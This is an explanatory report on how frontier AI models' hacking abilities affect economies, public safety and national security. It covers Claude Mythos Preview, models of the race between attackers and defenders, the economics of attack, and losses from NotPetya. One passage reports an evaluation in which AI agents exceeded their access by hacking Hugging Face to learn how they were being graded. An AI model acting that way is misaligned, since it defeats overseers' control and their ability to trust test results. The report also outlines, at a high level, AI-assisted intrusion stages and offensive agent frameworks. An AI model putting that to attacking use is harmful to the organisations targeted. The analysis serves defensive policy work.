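# AI hacking capabilities and the risk to the economy, public safety and national security

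## The argument and the terms it uses

AI hacking capability is the ability of an AI model to find weaknesses in software and turn them into working attacks. People who defend computer systems need much the same skill, so specialists call it dual-use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. The best-known warning about the harm is *Project Glasswing*, an announcement of 7 April 2026 by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. Anthropic wrote that the skill would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using it safely, and that the fallout "for economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe.

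The occasion was the new Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its hacking skill came from general gains in coding and reasoning, not from special training. Anthropic claimed that the model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and using software flaws, and that within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an outsider crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a video tool used in many other programs, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that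 Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for flaws that would let an outsider run code on someone else's machine, and by morning it had produced a complete, working method.

Outsiders could check little of this at first. Over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld the details and published digital fingerprints of some of its reports, which will let readers confirm later that the company had them at the time. Critics have also long suspected AI companies of using ominous talk about their own products as marketing. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes one outsider, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who called the project "a big deal, and really necessary". Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* offers better support, because Mozilla's own code was at stake.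 It reports that engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried an early version of the model and repaired 271 flaws that it found.

Anthropic said it held Mythos Preview back because the abilities that made it valuable to defenders could also speed up attacks if everyone had them. It gave this reason in the system card, the document in which an AI company describes a model's tests and risks. The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Its policy on catastrophic risks did not require the restriction. Since 6 October 2026, security professionals who qualify have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access, each of which includes the later Claude Mythos 5.1.

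### From a flaw to damage

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never lead to a working exploit. For example, Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into one, although it can crash the program.

An intrusion usually has several stages. Attackers pick a target and gain a foothold with a stolen password, a deceptive message or an exploit. The foothold often gives them few rights, so they look for a way to gain more. In testing, Mythos Preview did this by combining several vulnerabilities in Linux, the software on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. Attackers then move to other machines on the network until they reach something valuable.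 They do the damage at the end, when they copy secrets, lock files for ransom or stop equipment that the computers run, so defenders who notice them earlier can still cut the attack short. An exploit is therefore only part of an attack. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) lists finding targets, delivering the exploit and evading detection as steps that still take attackers time and resources.

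Researchers on the defenders' side find flaws by reading code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. They report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers and give them time before publishing it. Anthropic has human reviewers confirm its most serious finds, then tells the maintainer and releases the details no later than 135 days after that. The maintainer writes and publishes a correction, called a patch, which everyone who runs the software then has to install. A flaw is a zero-day if the maintainer does not know about it, or if attackers are already using it when it becomes public. Once a flaw is public and has a patch, it is called an N-day, and it stays dangerous on every machine that lacks the patch.

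Patch lag is the time between defenders' discovery of a flaw and the installation of the fix on the affected systems. The lag is especially risky once the patch is published, because attackers can compare the old version of the software with the new one to find the flaw. This used to be slow work for specialists. WannaCry, the malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. Organisations appear to have become slower at patching. According to SecurityWeek's report on the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches, the median time to full patching rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025, and organisations patched only 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of those attackers are known to use, down from 38 per cent.

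### Four premises

Anthropic's warning is a sentence long, and the reasoning behind it has to be filled in. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives much of it. Laid out in order, it has four premises:

1. AI models can do skilled offensive work cheaply and with little human help.
2. The skill spreads beyond the people who handle it carefully.
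3. Attackers put it to use faster than defenders repair what it exposes.
4. Shared software and shared suppliers turn single breaches into systemic harm, which is damage that spreads beyond the organisation attacked because many others depend on it or on the same software.

Controlled tests and the AI companies' own risk findings provide evidence on whether hacking work has become cheap. Some tests measure uplift, or how much better people perform with a model than with the tools they had before. Others have the model operate in a cyber range, a simulated network where attack and defence can be tried safely. The UK's AI Security Institute has confirmed that Mythos can carry out multi-stage network attacks by itself, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Xiao and colleagues gave 21 recent patches for the core of Windows to Mythos Preview,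 which built eight complete exploits for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Each exploit gave a low-privilege account full control of the machine. That is a strong result for one step of an intrusion, the step that most depended on scarce experts. Nobody was defending the test machine, so the result is much weaker evidence of what happens inside a bank with a security team on duty.

Hacking capabilities can spread by several routes. The most obvious is through open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities, so its maker can neither withdraw it nor enforce its safeguards. Stamos told Platformer in April 2026 that open-weight models would catch up in bug finding in "something like six months", and that every ransomware group would then be able to find and use flaws without leaving traces for the police. His timeline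 is one practitioner's estimate, and it concerns finding flaws. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was good at that but almost never managed to write an exploit unaided, so an open model that matched the best models at bug finding might still be less capable of carrying out attacks.

Rival companies are another route, since any laboratory that improves its models' coding may develop the same hacking capabilities. Goldstein observes that leading laboratories usually match each other within months. Thieves might also steal a model's weights. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 roundtable whose participants thought many AI laboratories had security closer to that of a university or a start-up than to what a sensitive national technology would get. Criminals can also misuse models that are on sale. In November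 2026 the FBI warned of criminals using ARTEX, an agentic offensive framework, which is software that lets an AI model carry out the steps of an intrusion by itself. Its developer built it for security testing, and it can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Enikos' *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek news site's account of Washington Post reporting.

Evidence on spread therefore comes from comparing open and closed models over time, from investigations of real attacks, and from intelligence agencies. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that models specialised for cyber attack were only months away, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Act now*. Investigations probably understate the spread, because an attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computers leaves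 no record with any AI company.

Whether attackers move faster than defenders is a question about the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or contain the attack. Theoretical models of the race and data on how quickly people find, exploit and patch flaws both help to answer it. Goldstein repeats the common saying that an attacker has to succeed only once and a defender every time. Xiao and colleagues give a more exact comparison, using Microsoft's automatic service for updating fleets of Windows machines, which is probably among the faster arrangements in use. The service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those machines received the update.

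Finding flaws faster is also of little help to defenders if they cannot deal with the reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a backlog that has already forced some programmes that accept flaw reports to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Verizon's figures support this, but the 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

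The evidence on systemic harm comes from records of past attacks and software failures, and from financial models of attacks that have not happened. Weaknesses that could lead to such harm are easy to find. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* notes that in August 2026 researchers found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language used by roughly 70 per cent of the world's websites. A single supplier can also expose many organisations at once. In one attack that the FBI described, hackers broke into a company that keeps backups for others and used its connections to try to enter more than 2,250 of its clients' systems.

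The importance of each premise depends on the outcome. Many separate thefts could cost an economy a great deal without a chain reaction, and a single breach at a hospital can kill. An enemy state with its own AI laboratories does not need to get hacking skill from others. All the premises together matter most for the claim that AI hacking could damage an entire economy at once.

### The harms, and who intends them

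Economic loss means the money and output that victims lose. Anthropic said the worldwide cost of cybercrime is hard to estimate but is perhaps $500 billion a year. In November 2026, David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency (NSA), said that more than 30 AI agents (programs in which a model acts by itself over many steps) had taken 14 minutes to overwhelm one company's defences, steal its data and lock its files for ransom.

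Attackers threaten lives and essential services when they reach critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would endanger life, the economy or the state, such as power, water, hospitals and payments. Many of these systems run old software. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks told Goldstein that operators often leave it without updates for years, because a change may break the link with other equipment or set off cascading failures. After attackers hit a single American pipeline operator in 2021, more than 1,000 filling stations had run dry by the fifth day, according to Grout in *The Eagle and the Arrow*. Frightened drivers had emptied most of them, although there was no real shortage. The size of this sort of harm can evidently depend on how the public reacts, so it is difficult to predict from the technical details of a breach.

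Loss of state secrets or military readiness is the harm least visible to outsiders. In December 2026 the NSA said that recent developments in AI posed "a significant threat" to information security. TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* describes the fear that AI will soon break encryption that banks and governments rely on. A state that managed this could read another's protected messages. Companies had disclosed some of the recent developments only in private, so the public has little means of judging how close AI is to breaking this encryption.

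Kennedy's ransom case was misuse, in which people used AI tools to rob a company. In unsanctioned AI action, a system does something its operators neither ordered nor allowed. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the most prominent example. During an evaluation, hundreds of agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Such an incident still counts as evidence of what models can do, but the remedy is for the laboratory to contain its own systems better, and that would not stop a criminal with a downloaded model. The argument examined here concerns misuse.

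### The case for the defenders

Mozilla's engineers conclude from their 271 flaws that defenders can now hope to find every flaw in a program. They argue that attackers have had the advantage until now because a large program has too many places to guard, and an attacker can spend months of expensive expert effort on finding one flaw that the defenders' tools missed. If machines can cheaply find whatever an expert can find, the maker can search the whole program, and the attacker's months of effort lose their value. Mozilla also reports that the model found nothing that an elite human researcher could not have found. From this it infers that there is no hidden class of stranger flaws and that the supply of defects will run out. The engineers add that AI-written code could outgrow human understanding, in which case new flaws might appear as fast as anyone removes the old ones.

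How far this applies depends on the software. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox for some of their tests partly because it is close to the best case for a defender. It downloads its own updates and needs only a restart to apply them. Industrial control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows, or firmware that only the vendor can change. Even if the vendor finds and fixes every flaw in such a product, the installed machines may stay as exposed as before until they are patched, or become more exposed, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

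Another counterargument is that attackers mostly don't need anything new. The experts at the July 2025 roundtable broadly agreed that criminals and state hackers still relied on deceptive messages, stolen logins and known flaws, because these methods work and make money. One said that bad actors make plenty of money without AI. On this view, the remedy is still to install patches and protect passwords. The roundtable took place nine months before Mythos Preview, and attack methods have since changed somewhat. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the use of software flaws has overtaken stolen logins as the most common way in, for the first time in the study's 19 years. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute this more to slow patching than to AI, although they expect new models to make the problem worse.

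Bloomberg Opinion's editors also cite Google's threat-intelligence team, which found that monthly disclosures of flaws roughly doubled over the first half of 2026 and that hackers had exploited only about 0.2 per cent of all flaws found. The low percentage is only partly reassuring, because it falls whenever defenders publish more flaws, even if attackers are just as active, and because WannaCry caused its damage with very few flaws. The claim that known measures would stop most breaches also offers little reassurance, since organisations left unpatched about three in four of the flaws they had the most reason to fix.

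The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the end, and they cite fuzzing, which raised the same fears when it was new and is now a standard defensive tool. They fear the period before defenders come out ahead, which they think could be "tumultuous" however carefully laboratories release their models. Mozilla acknowledges in its post that the work "can feel terrifying in the immediate term". The two sides still disagree about how long this period will last and how much attackers can do in it. It could last for years for systems that their owners can seldom take offline to update.

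## Models of the race between attackers and defenders

The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the offence-defence balance in 1978 as a way of judging how likely states are to fight, since a state has less reason to attack when defence is easy. On land the defender usually has the advantage, and by an old rule of thumb an invader needs three times the defender's forces. Many officials and scholars believe attackers have the advantage on computer networks, but they disagree on what to measure. Lohn (2025) explains in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that some compare spending, some compare damage, and others ask how much inconvenience defence imposes on ordinary users. Even estimates of the cost of an offensive operation span a factor of a million.

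Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) argues against sweeping claims about whether offence or defence has the advantage. For one pair of opponents at a time, she compares the value of the attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of the defence to the defender, minus its cost. An expensive attack can still be worthwhile if the attacker values the result enough. The costs depend heavily on how well each organisation manages complicated technology. Her test case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged uranium-enrichment machinery in Iran. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost the defenders, and it was relatively ineffective. The Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a policy brief based on her article, adds that offence and defence need similar skills. It attributes most of the apparent offensive advantage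 to attackers' simpler goals and defenders' poor management.

Stuxnet is a single case, and an unusually demanding one, because the attackers wanted to break physical machines. Slayton finds that attackers have less of an advantage against such targets. A criminal who only wants to lock an office's files has a much easier job, so her result is more reassuring about sabotage than about theft and extortion.

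How far AI shifts the balance between attackers and defenders matters more to the argument about AI than where that balance stands now. Risk researchers use the term marginal risk for the danger that AI adds to what attackers could already do. Lohn collected nine arguments that the defence has the advantage and nine that the offence does, and asked how better AI would affect each. He found that it would strengthen some arguments on both sides and weaken others, and concluded that there is no single answer.

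### When both sides get better

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both invest more. As Murphy and Stone (2025) summarise the answer for cybersecurity in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, more investment on both sides tends to help the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. This is because an attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, but a system that does not change has a finite number of flaws.

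Suppose that attackers and defenders, working independently, each find any given flaw with probability p. The chance that attackers find it and defenders miss it is then p × (1 − p). If both sides find 10 per cent of the flaws, attackers have 9 per cent of them to themselves. That share rises to 25 per cent when both find half, then falls to 9 per cent when both find 90 per cent and 1 per cent when both find 99 per cent. An AI model that improved both sides equally would therefore increase the attackers' share until each side found half the flaws, and reduce it after that. This fits the expectation of Carlini and colleagues that defenders will come out ahead after a dangerous transition. Even when both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws, though, attackers would still have about ten unfixed flaws to use in a program that started with 1,000.

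Other technologies may not follow this pattern. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation across military scenarios, with missiles, for example, likely to favour the offence. The assumption that the system stays fixed is also strong. Murphy and Stone point out that software rarely stops changing, and that new features, suppliers' changes and even repairs can introduce new flaws.

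How quickly flaws run out therefore matters, and *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) tries to estimate this. It models the number of new flaws found per week as C·t^(−α), where t is the time in weeks, C is the initial rate, and α measures how quickly the rate falls. For simple fuzzing, α is between 2 and 4, and it stops finding new flaws after a few months. For participants in bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, α is about 0.4. On these estimates, they would still find a new flaw in the same program about every two weeks after ten years. A searcher with the same initial rate and an α ten times smaller would still find nearly five a week at that point.

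The effect of AI thus depends on whether it works more like a faster fuzzer or a more inventive person. Before releasing a program, its maker can use a faster fuzzer to find most of the flaws that tool can detect, so attackers who later run the same tool will find little. A more inventive searcher will keep finding flaws for years after release, and each one will need a patch. Lohn and Jackson warn that inventive tools could therefore be counterproductive. Mozilla's engineers expect the supply of defects to run out. Lohn and Jackson accept that it is finite, but in 2022 they saw no sign that human researchers were close to exhausting it. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* lists the number of flaws, and whether AI will find the subtler ones, among the unknowns that will decide the contest.

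### A simple race

None of this arithmetic includes time, which matters because an attacker can use a flaw until the fix is installed. The small model below adds time. It is this report's own illustration and uses assumed numbers.

Attackers find a given flaw at a rate of a per year, and defenders find it at a rate of d per year. A rate of 0.1 means that a side would take ten years on average. The fix reaches the machines L years after the defenders find the flaw, so L is the patch lag. Defenders win if they find the flaw first, which has a chance of d/(a+d), and if attackers then fail to find it during the lag, which has a chance of e^(−aL). The attackers' chance of finding the flaw before the fix is installed is therefore:

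1 − (d/(a+d)) · e^(−aL)

| Case | a | d | L | Attackers' chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides slow | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 months | 51% |
| Both sides slow, slow repair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 years | 59% |
| Both sides ten times faster | 1 | 1 | 3 months | 61% |
| Both sides ten times faster, slow repair | 1 | 1 | 2 years | 93% |
| Only defenders ten times faster | 0.1 | 1 | 3 months | 11% |

When discovery speeds up equally for both sides, the attackers' chance rises because the lag stays the same. To bring that chance back to 51 per cent after a tenfold speed-up, defenders would have to cut the lag from three months to about nine days. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, it was aiming for roughly the case in which only defenders have the tool. The defenders' advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model.

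How long attackers can use a flaw matters as well as their chance of winning the race, and faster discovery on both sides shortens that time. In the slow world with a three-month lag, attackers can use an average flaw for about five years before the fix arrives, mostly because they sometimes find it long before defenders do. When both sides are ten times faster, that average falls to about eight months. So with fast discovery, attackers could reach more flaws in time but would have much less time to use each one. As long as the two sides are equally fast, though, the average can never fall below the lag. For an organisation that takes two years to install fixes, the tenfold speed-up cuts the average from about six years to just over the two-year minimum.

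The model's most serious omission is that a published patch can reveal the flaw. In the favourable case, only defenders have the tool. If the three-month lag in that case consists of one month to write the patch and two months to install it, and attackers need a month on average to work out the flaw from the published patch, their chance rises from 11 per cent to 88 per cent. Mythos Preview took far less than a month in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. A patch can also point to flaws that it does not fix. Murphy and Stone describe how Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, in 2025, and how Chinese state hackers were attacking a similar, unpatched flaw there days later.

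The model also treats attackers' and defenders' searches as independent. If both run the same AI model on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and whoever runs it first has the advantage. But a weaker tool could still beat a stronger one if it searched differently. Lohn imagines a defender whose AI has found and blocked a million possible ways in, and an attacker whose inferior AI has found only a thousand. The attacker can still get in if one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million, but not if the stronger AI has found them all.

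Real rates are not constant, and an attacker who finds a flaw still needs a working exploit. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, which put the average time from flaw to exploit at about three weeks. Lohn and Jackson deal with this stage in a second model, fitted to records of real patches and exploits, which starts on the day a flaw becomes public. In their data 78 per cent of flaws already had a patch on that day, so defenders seldom had to wait for one to be written. Installing it took much longer, and for a typical flaw about half of the affected systems still lacked the patch after 100 days.

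Lohn and Jackson then changed the inputs to see what AI might do. According to *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where both worked, tools that wrote both exploits and patches instantly would leave 30 per cent more systems exposed on day 100 than if neither side had them. If organisations instead installed patches five times faster, the peak number of exposed flaws would fall by about a quarter. On Lohn and Jackson's installation curve, the share of systems still unpatched on day 100 would fall from about 50 per cent to about 3 per cent. These results rest on data from before 2022, and Lohn and Jackson say the uncertainty is too great for precise projections. But both their model and the simpler race show that AI that writes patches helps defenders much less than anything that gets patches installed.

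### When a target is worth attacking

Models of a race over a single flaw do not predict how many organisations will be attacked. For criminals who want money, a target is worth attacking only if its value multiplied by the chance of success exceeds the cost of the attack. If an attack costs $10,000 in skilled labour and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the target must be worth more than $200,000. If AI cuts the cost to $200 and the success rate stays the same, any target worth more than $4,000 becomes profitable.

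*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the main economic argument that cheaper attempts can make more targets worth attacking, even if the attacker's AI gets no better at breaking in. AI agents do not have to be expert hackers, because criminals already tolerate repeated failure and need only a few successes if each attempt is cheap. If an attempt costs $200 and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, attackers break even on average when a success yields $4,000. To raise that threshold to $200,000, defenders would have to cut the success rate to 0.1 per cent.

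Zhuo and colleagues also expect AI to make obscure software worth attacking. Writing an exploit costs roughly the same whether ten organisations use the program or ten million, so attackers have concentrated on popular products. In Windows tests by Xiao and colleagues, an exploit cost $2,000 on average. At that price, an exploit for a program used by only ten organisations adds $200 to the cost of attacking each one. Researchers know Windows extremely well, so an exploit for an unfamiliar product may cost more, and the $2,000 doesn't cover the rest of the intrusion.

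The threat of punishment also raises the attacker's costs. If every attempt carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a punishment that the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid, the expected cost of each attempt rises by $1,000. For the attack that costs $10,000, this raises the threshold only from $200,000 to $220,000. For the attack that costs $200, it raises the threshold from $4,000 to $24,000. As labour gets cheaper, the fear of arrest therefore becomes the largest part of the cost, and the police matter more.

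Researchers disagree about whether that fear will last. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make criminals bolder by removing many of the clues that investigators use, such as reused code, working hours and personal habits. Lohn is less sure, because the attackers' infrastructure, motives and intercepted messages would still give them away, and AI could help investigators put such evidence together.

The threshold depends on what an attacker can collect, which may be far less than the victim loses. A small clinic might lose weeks of work but be able to pay only $4,000. The calculation also fits states badly, since a government that wants secrets or access to a rival's power grid does not need to make a profit. The calculation is a useful guide to criminal extortion, where it clearly predicts that attacks will spread to smaller victims.

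### Claimed asymmetries and the replies

The most common argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need to succeed only once. This is true across campaigns, but within a campaign the attacker usually has to get past every layer of defence unnoticed. An attacker with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of ten steps unnoticed has about an 11 per cent chance of passing all ten. Ten independent campaigns of this kind would succeed at least once about 68 per cent of the time. Easy repetition can therefore undo much of the benefit of layered defences, unless failures set the attacker back. Lohn argues that they often do, because a failed attempt can expose the attacker's methods and equipment, and defenders can warn each other.

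Lohn and Jackson worked through this trade-off for phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to trick people into giving access. Sending more messages raises the chance that somebody clicks, but also the chance that somebody reports one. With 2022-style messages, an attacker did best by sending 26, which gave a 28 per cent chance of getting in undetected. If AI could write as persuasively as a person who researches each victim, nine messages would give an 84 per cent chance. Automatic detection that caught a quarter of these messages would bring the chance back down to 28 per cent. Lohn and Jackson call that detection rate optimistic, and they assume that one reported message allows defenders to find all the others. Still, the example shows that better attacks need not succeed more often if detection also improves.

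Another reply is that defenders control the systems being attacked. They design the network, can search their source code for flaws before release, and can run as much computing equipment as they can afford. An intruder has to use the victim's machines or send data out, and risks detection either way. Lohn gives the example of a gigabyte of software, which a defender can easily scan for flaws but an intruder cannot. Defenders lose this advantage with open-source software, because anyone can study its code on their own computers.

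Withers (2025) warns in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, that the cost of running AI could favor attackers. The most capable AI increasingly needs a lot of computing power each time it runs. If this continues, defenders may not be able to afford the best AI for everything they protect, while attackers can still afford to aim it at one part. The maker of a single program can avoid this problem, as Mozilla did with Firefox, but a hospital group with thousands of devices from hundreds of suppliers probably can't.

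Defenders also benefit from numbers, because far more people defend computers than attack them, and a flaw that one defender finds can lead to a fix for everybody who runs the program. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* expects this advantage to grow if defensive AI systems share their discoveries automatically. *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal International Security, argues that defence has more to gain from AI automation than offence does, because offence requires creative deception. The quality of an attacker's deception would then limit what the attacks achieve, however many AI could launch. That may hold for a spy who has to stay hidden for months, but it is less persuasive for criminals, who can succeed even if most of their attempts are discovered.

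Attackers can tolerate errors more easily than defenders can. An attacker whose tool crashes the target or fails to get in can usually try somewhere else, but a defender's mistake can disrupt systems that other people are using. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many sectors. Organisations therefore test patches before installing them, limit restarts and require managers' approval, and each of these precautions delays the fix.

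Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published an argument on 21 September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI in the way that attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began with a maxim he credited to the security researcher Halvar Flake: attackers face technical problems, and defenders face political ones. An attacking AI gets a clear signal because its exploit either works or doesn't, and automated tools are good at tasks with clear signals. Defenders often get no such signal, since they may not know whether a firewall rule stopped an intruder or no intruder ever came. A wrong move can also shut down the business that the defender is trying to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

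Requiring human approval for each step of an attack slows down only those who want to behave responsibly, because a criminal can simply approve every step, as Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) note in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. They expect AI to favour attackers in the short term, though in the long run it may give many more organisations access to good defence. Zhuo and colleagues also think that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders, citing Potter and colleagues (2025).

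Chismon's argument explains why defensive AI is slow to arrive, but it does not prove that attackers are already winning. Martin notes that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June 2026 and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Chismon's objection also does not apply to some defensive work, such as searching source code for flaws, which interrupts no service and in which a crash is a fairly clear sign of success. It applies mainly to responding to intruders and changing live systems, for which the NCSC offers a framework that ranks each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Chismon suggests that organisations start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports, and improve their ordinary security in the meantime. Contests between attacking and defending AI agents can test part of his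 claim, although a simulated network has no real customers whose service could be disrupted.

### Organisations that cannot keep up

Most of these replies depend on a defender who has money, staff and the freedom to act. Murphy and Stone call such companies leading-edge organisations. They argue that most others are trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. The survey recorded policies, so actual practice may be worse. A model in which both sides invest more does not describe trailing-edge organisations, because only the attackers are investing.

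Large companies can also fail to patch known flaws. In March 2017 the American credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in open-source software it used and immediately began patching, but staff missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it two months later, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice them. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not followed the advice. More money for finding flaws would not have helped, because Equifax already knew about this one.

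Neglect of this kind has often been a reasonable gamble, because there were fewer skilled attackers than vulnerable organisations, and a small company with nothing obviously worth stealing could expect to escape attention. Murphy and Stone's central claim is that AI ends this protection. They expect AI to take over work that used to need a skilled person, to bring in attackers with little training, and to make culprits harder to trace. The break-even calculation also suggests that the protection will end. A company worth $50,000 to a criminal is safe when the threshold is $200,000, however weak its defences, but attractive when the threshold is $4,000.

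Custom software makes this worse. When a program is written for a single company, attackers are the only outsiders with a reason to look for flaws in it. In the race model, d is therefore close to zero, so attackers who look for a flaw will almost always find it first, though in the past hardly any looked. Software from a small supplier can be almost as exposed. Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption program, was discovered in 2014. The fix was simple, but owners of industrial equipment had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its own product, and where the manufacturer had gone out of business the fix never came.

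AI could help small organisations more than anyone else. Lohn suggests that if expert-level AI became widely available, a small organisation could protect itself as well as a large company does now, and might even be harder to attack because it has fewer systems to guard. Murphy and Stone agree that AI could keep an accurate inventory of machines, which might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application, and that small firms benefit when their suppliers ship safer code. They doubt that the other benefits will come quickly. Code is written in a few languages, so one tool can check the code of many companies, but networks differ, so each company has to fit the tools to its own. This takes staff, who are already scarce, and a wave of attacks would send many organisations looking for the same people at once.

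*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the same difficulty for hospitals and public utilities, where patching interrupts work that people depend on. It warns of a "discovery boom", in which AI uncovers years of accumulated flaws faster than these operators can repair them. Even a well-run hospital might then have to choose between shutting down a system to repair it and leaving it open to attack.

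Organisations that choose to wait do not bear all of the resulting harm. Companies seldom have to pay for the damage that a breach does to their customers, so their spending on security reflects only their own losses. Attackers may not foresee the wider harm either. Murphy and Stone note that the group alleged to have attacked the American pipeline operator in 2021 denied intending to cause fuel shortages. A criminal who picks a small supplier because it is easy to attack may not know who depends on it.

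## Losses from past cyberattacks and software failures

The costliest cyberattack on record began in June 2017, when attackers hid a destructive program called NotPetya in updates to M.E.Doc, a small supplier's tax and accounting software. Most companies doing business in Ukraine used M.E.Doc. AI had no reported role in this attack or the others described here, so they give a baseline for the harm that hackers and faulty software can do without it.

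NotPetya spread from machine to machine automatically. According to a Columbia University case study (Columbia SIPA, 2022), it combined two existing tools. The first was EternalBlue, a Windows exploit built by the NSA and later stolen. WannaCry had used the same exploit in May 2017, and Microsoft had released a patch 105 days before NotPetya. The second tool, Mimikatz, collected passwords, which let NotPetya enter even patched machines. A single office in Ukraine could therefore bring down its parent company's computers on other continents. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files. Britain and the United States blamed Russia in February 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had also been hit.

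The usual figure for the worldwide damage from the NotPetya cyberattack is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018, without a public breakdown. An official statement in February 2018 put the damage only in the "billions of dollars" (Insurance Journal, 2018).

A *Wired* list on the digital newsstand Zinio gives the losses that six large victims reported. The American drug maker Merck lost the most, $870 million, followed by the delivery company FedEx, the building-materials maker Saint-Gobain, the shipping line Maersk, the snack company Mondelēz and the consumer-goods company Reckitt Benckiser. Together they lost about $2.3 billion, less than a quarter of the White House total. The rest would have to come from Ukrainian organisations, companies that published no figure and losses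 further along the supply chain.

Even these companies' own figures are rough. Maersk expected to lose $200 million to $300 million, according to CSHub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M*. SiliconANGLE noted that Reckitt's $129 million was lost revenue and excluded the cost of restoring its systems. Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, about 60 per cent more than the listed figure.

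Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without borders*, compared companies that bought from firms directly hit by the 2017 NotPetya attack with similar companies that did not. The customers' profits fell too, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold. Losses were larger for customers with few alternative suppliers and, according to a 2020 draft of the paper, for those whose suppliers made specialised inputs. Cash reserves and bank credit lines helped customers keep up investment and employment, but the attack caused lasting changes in who bought from whom.

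In a discussion of the 2020 draft, Gofman (2020) distinguished three ways such losses spread between companies. A company that stops working buys less from its suppliers and delivers less to its customers. It may also give customers less time to pay and ask suppliers for more time, which spreads a shortage of cash. Finally, the malicious software can pass between connected computer systems.

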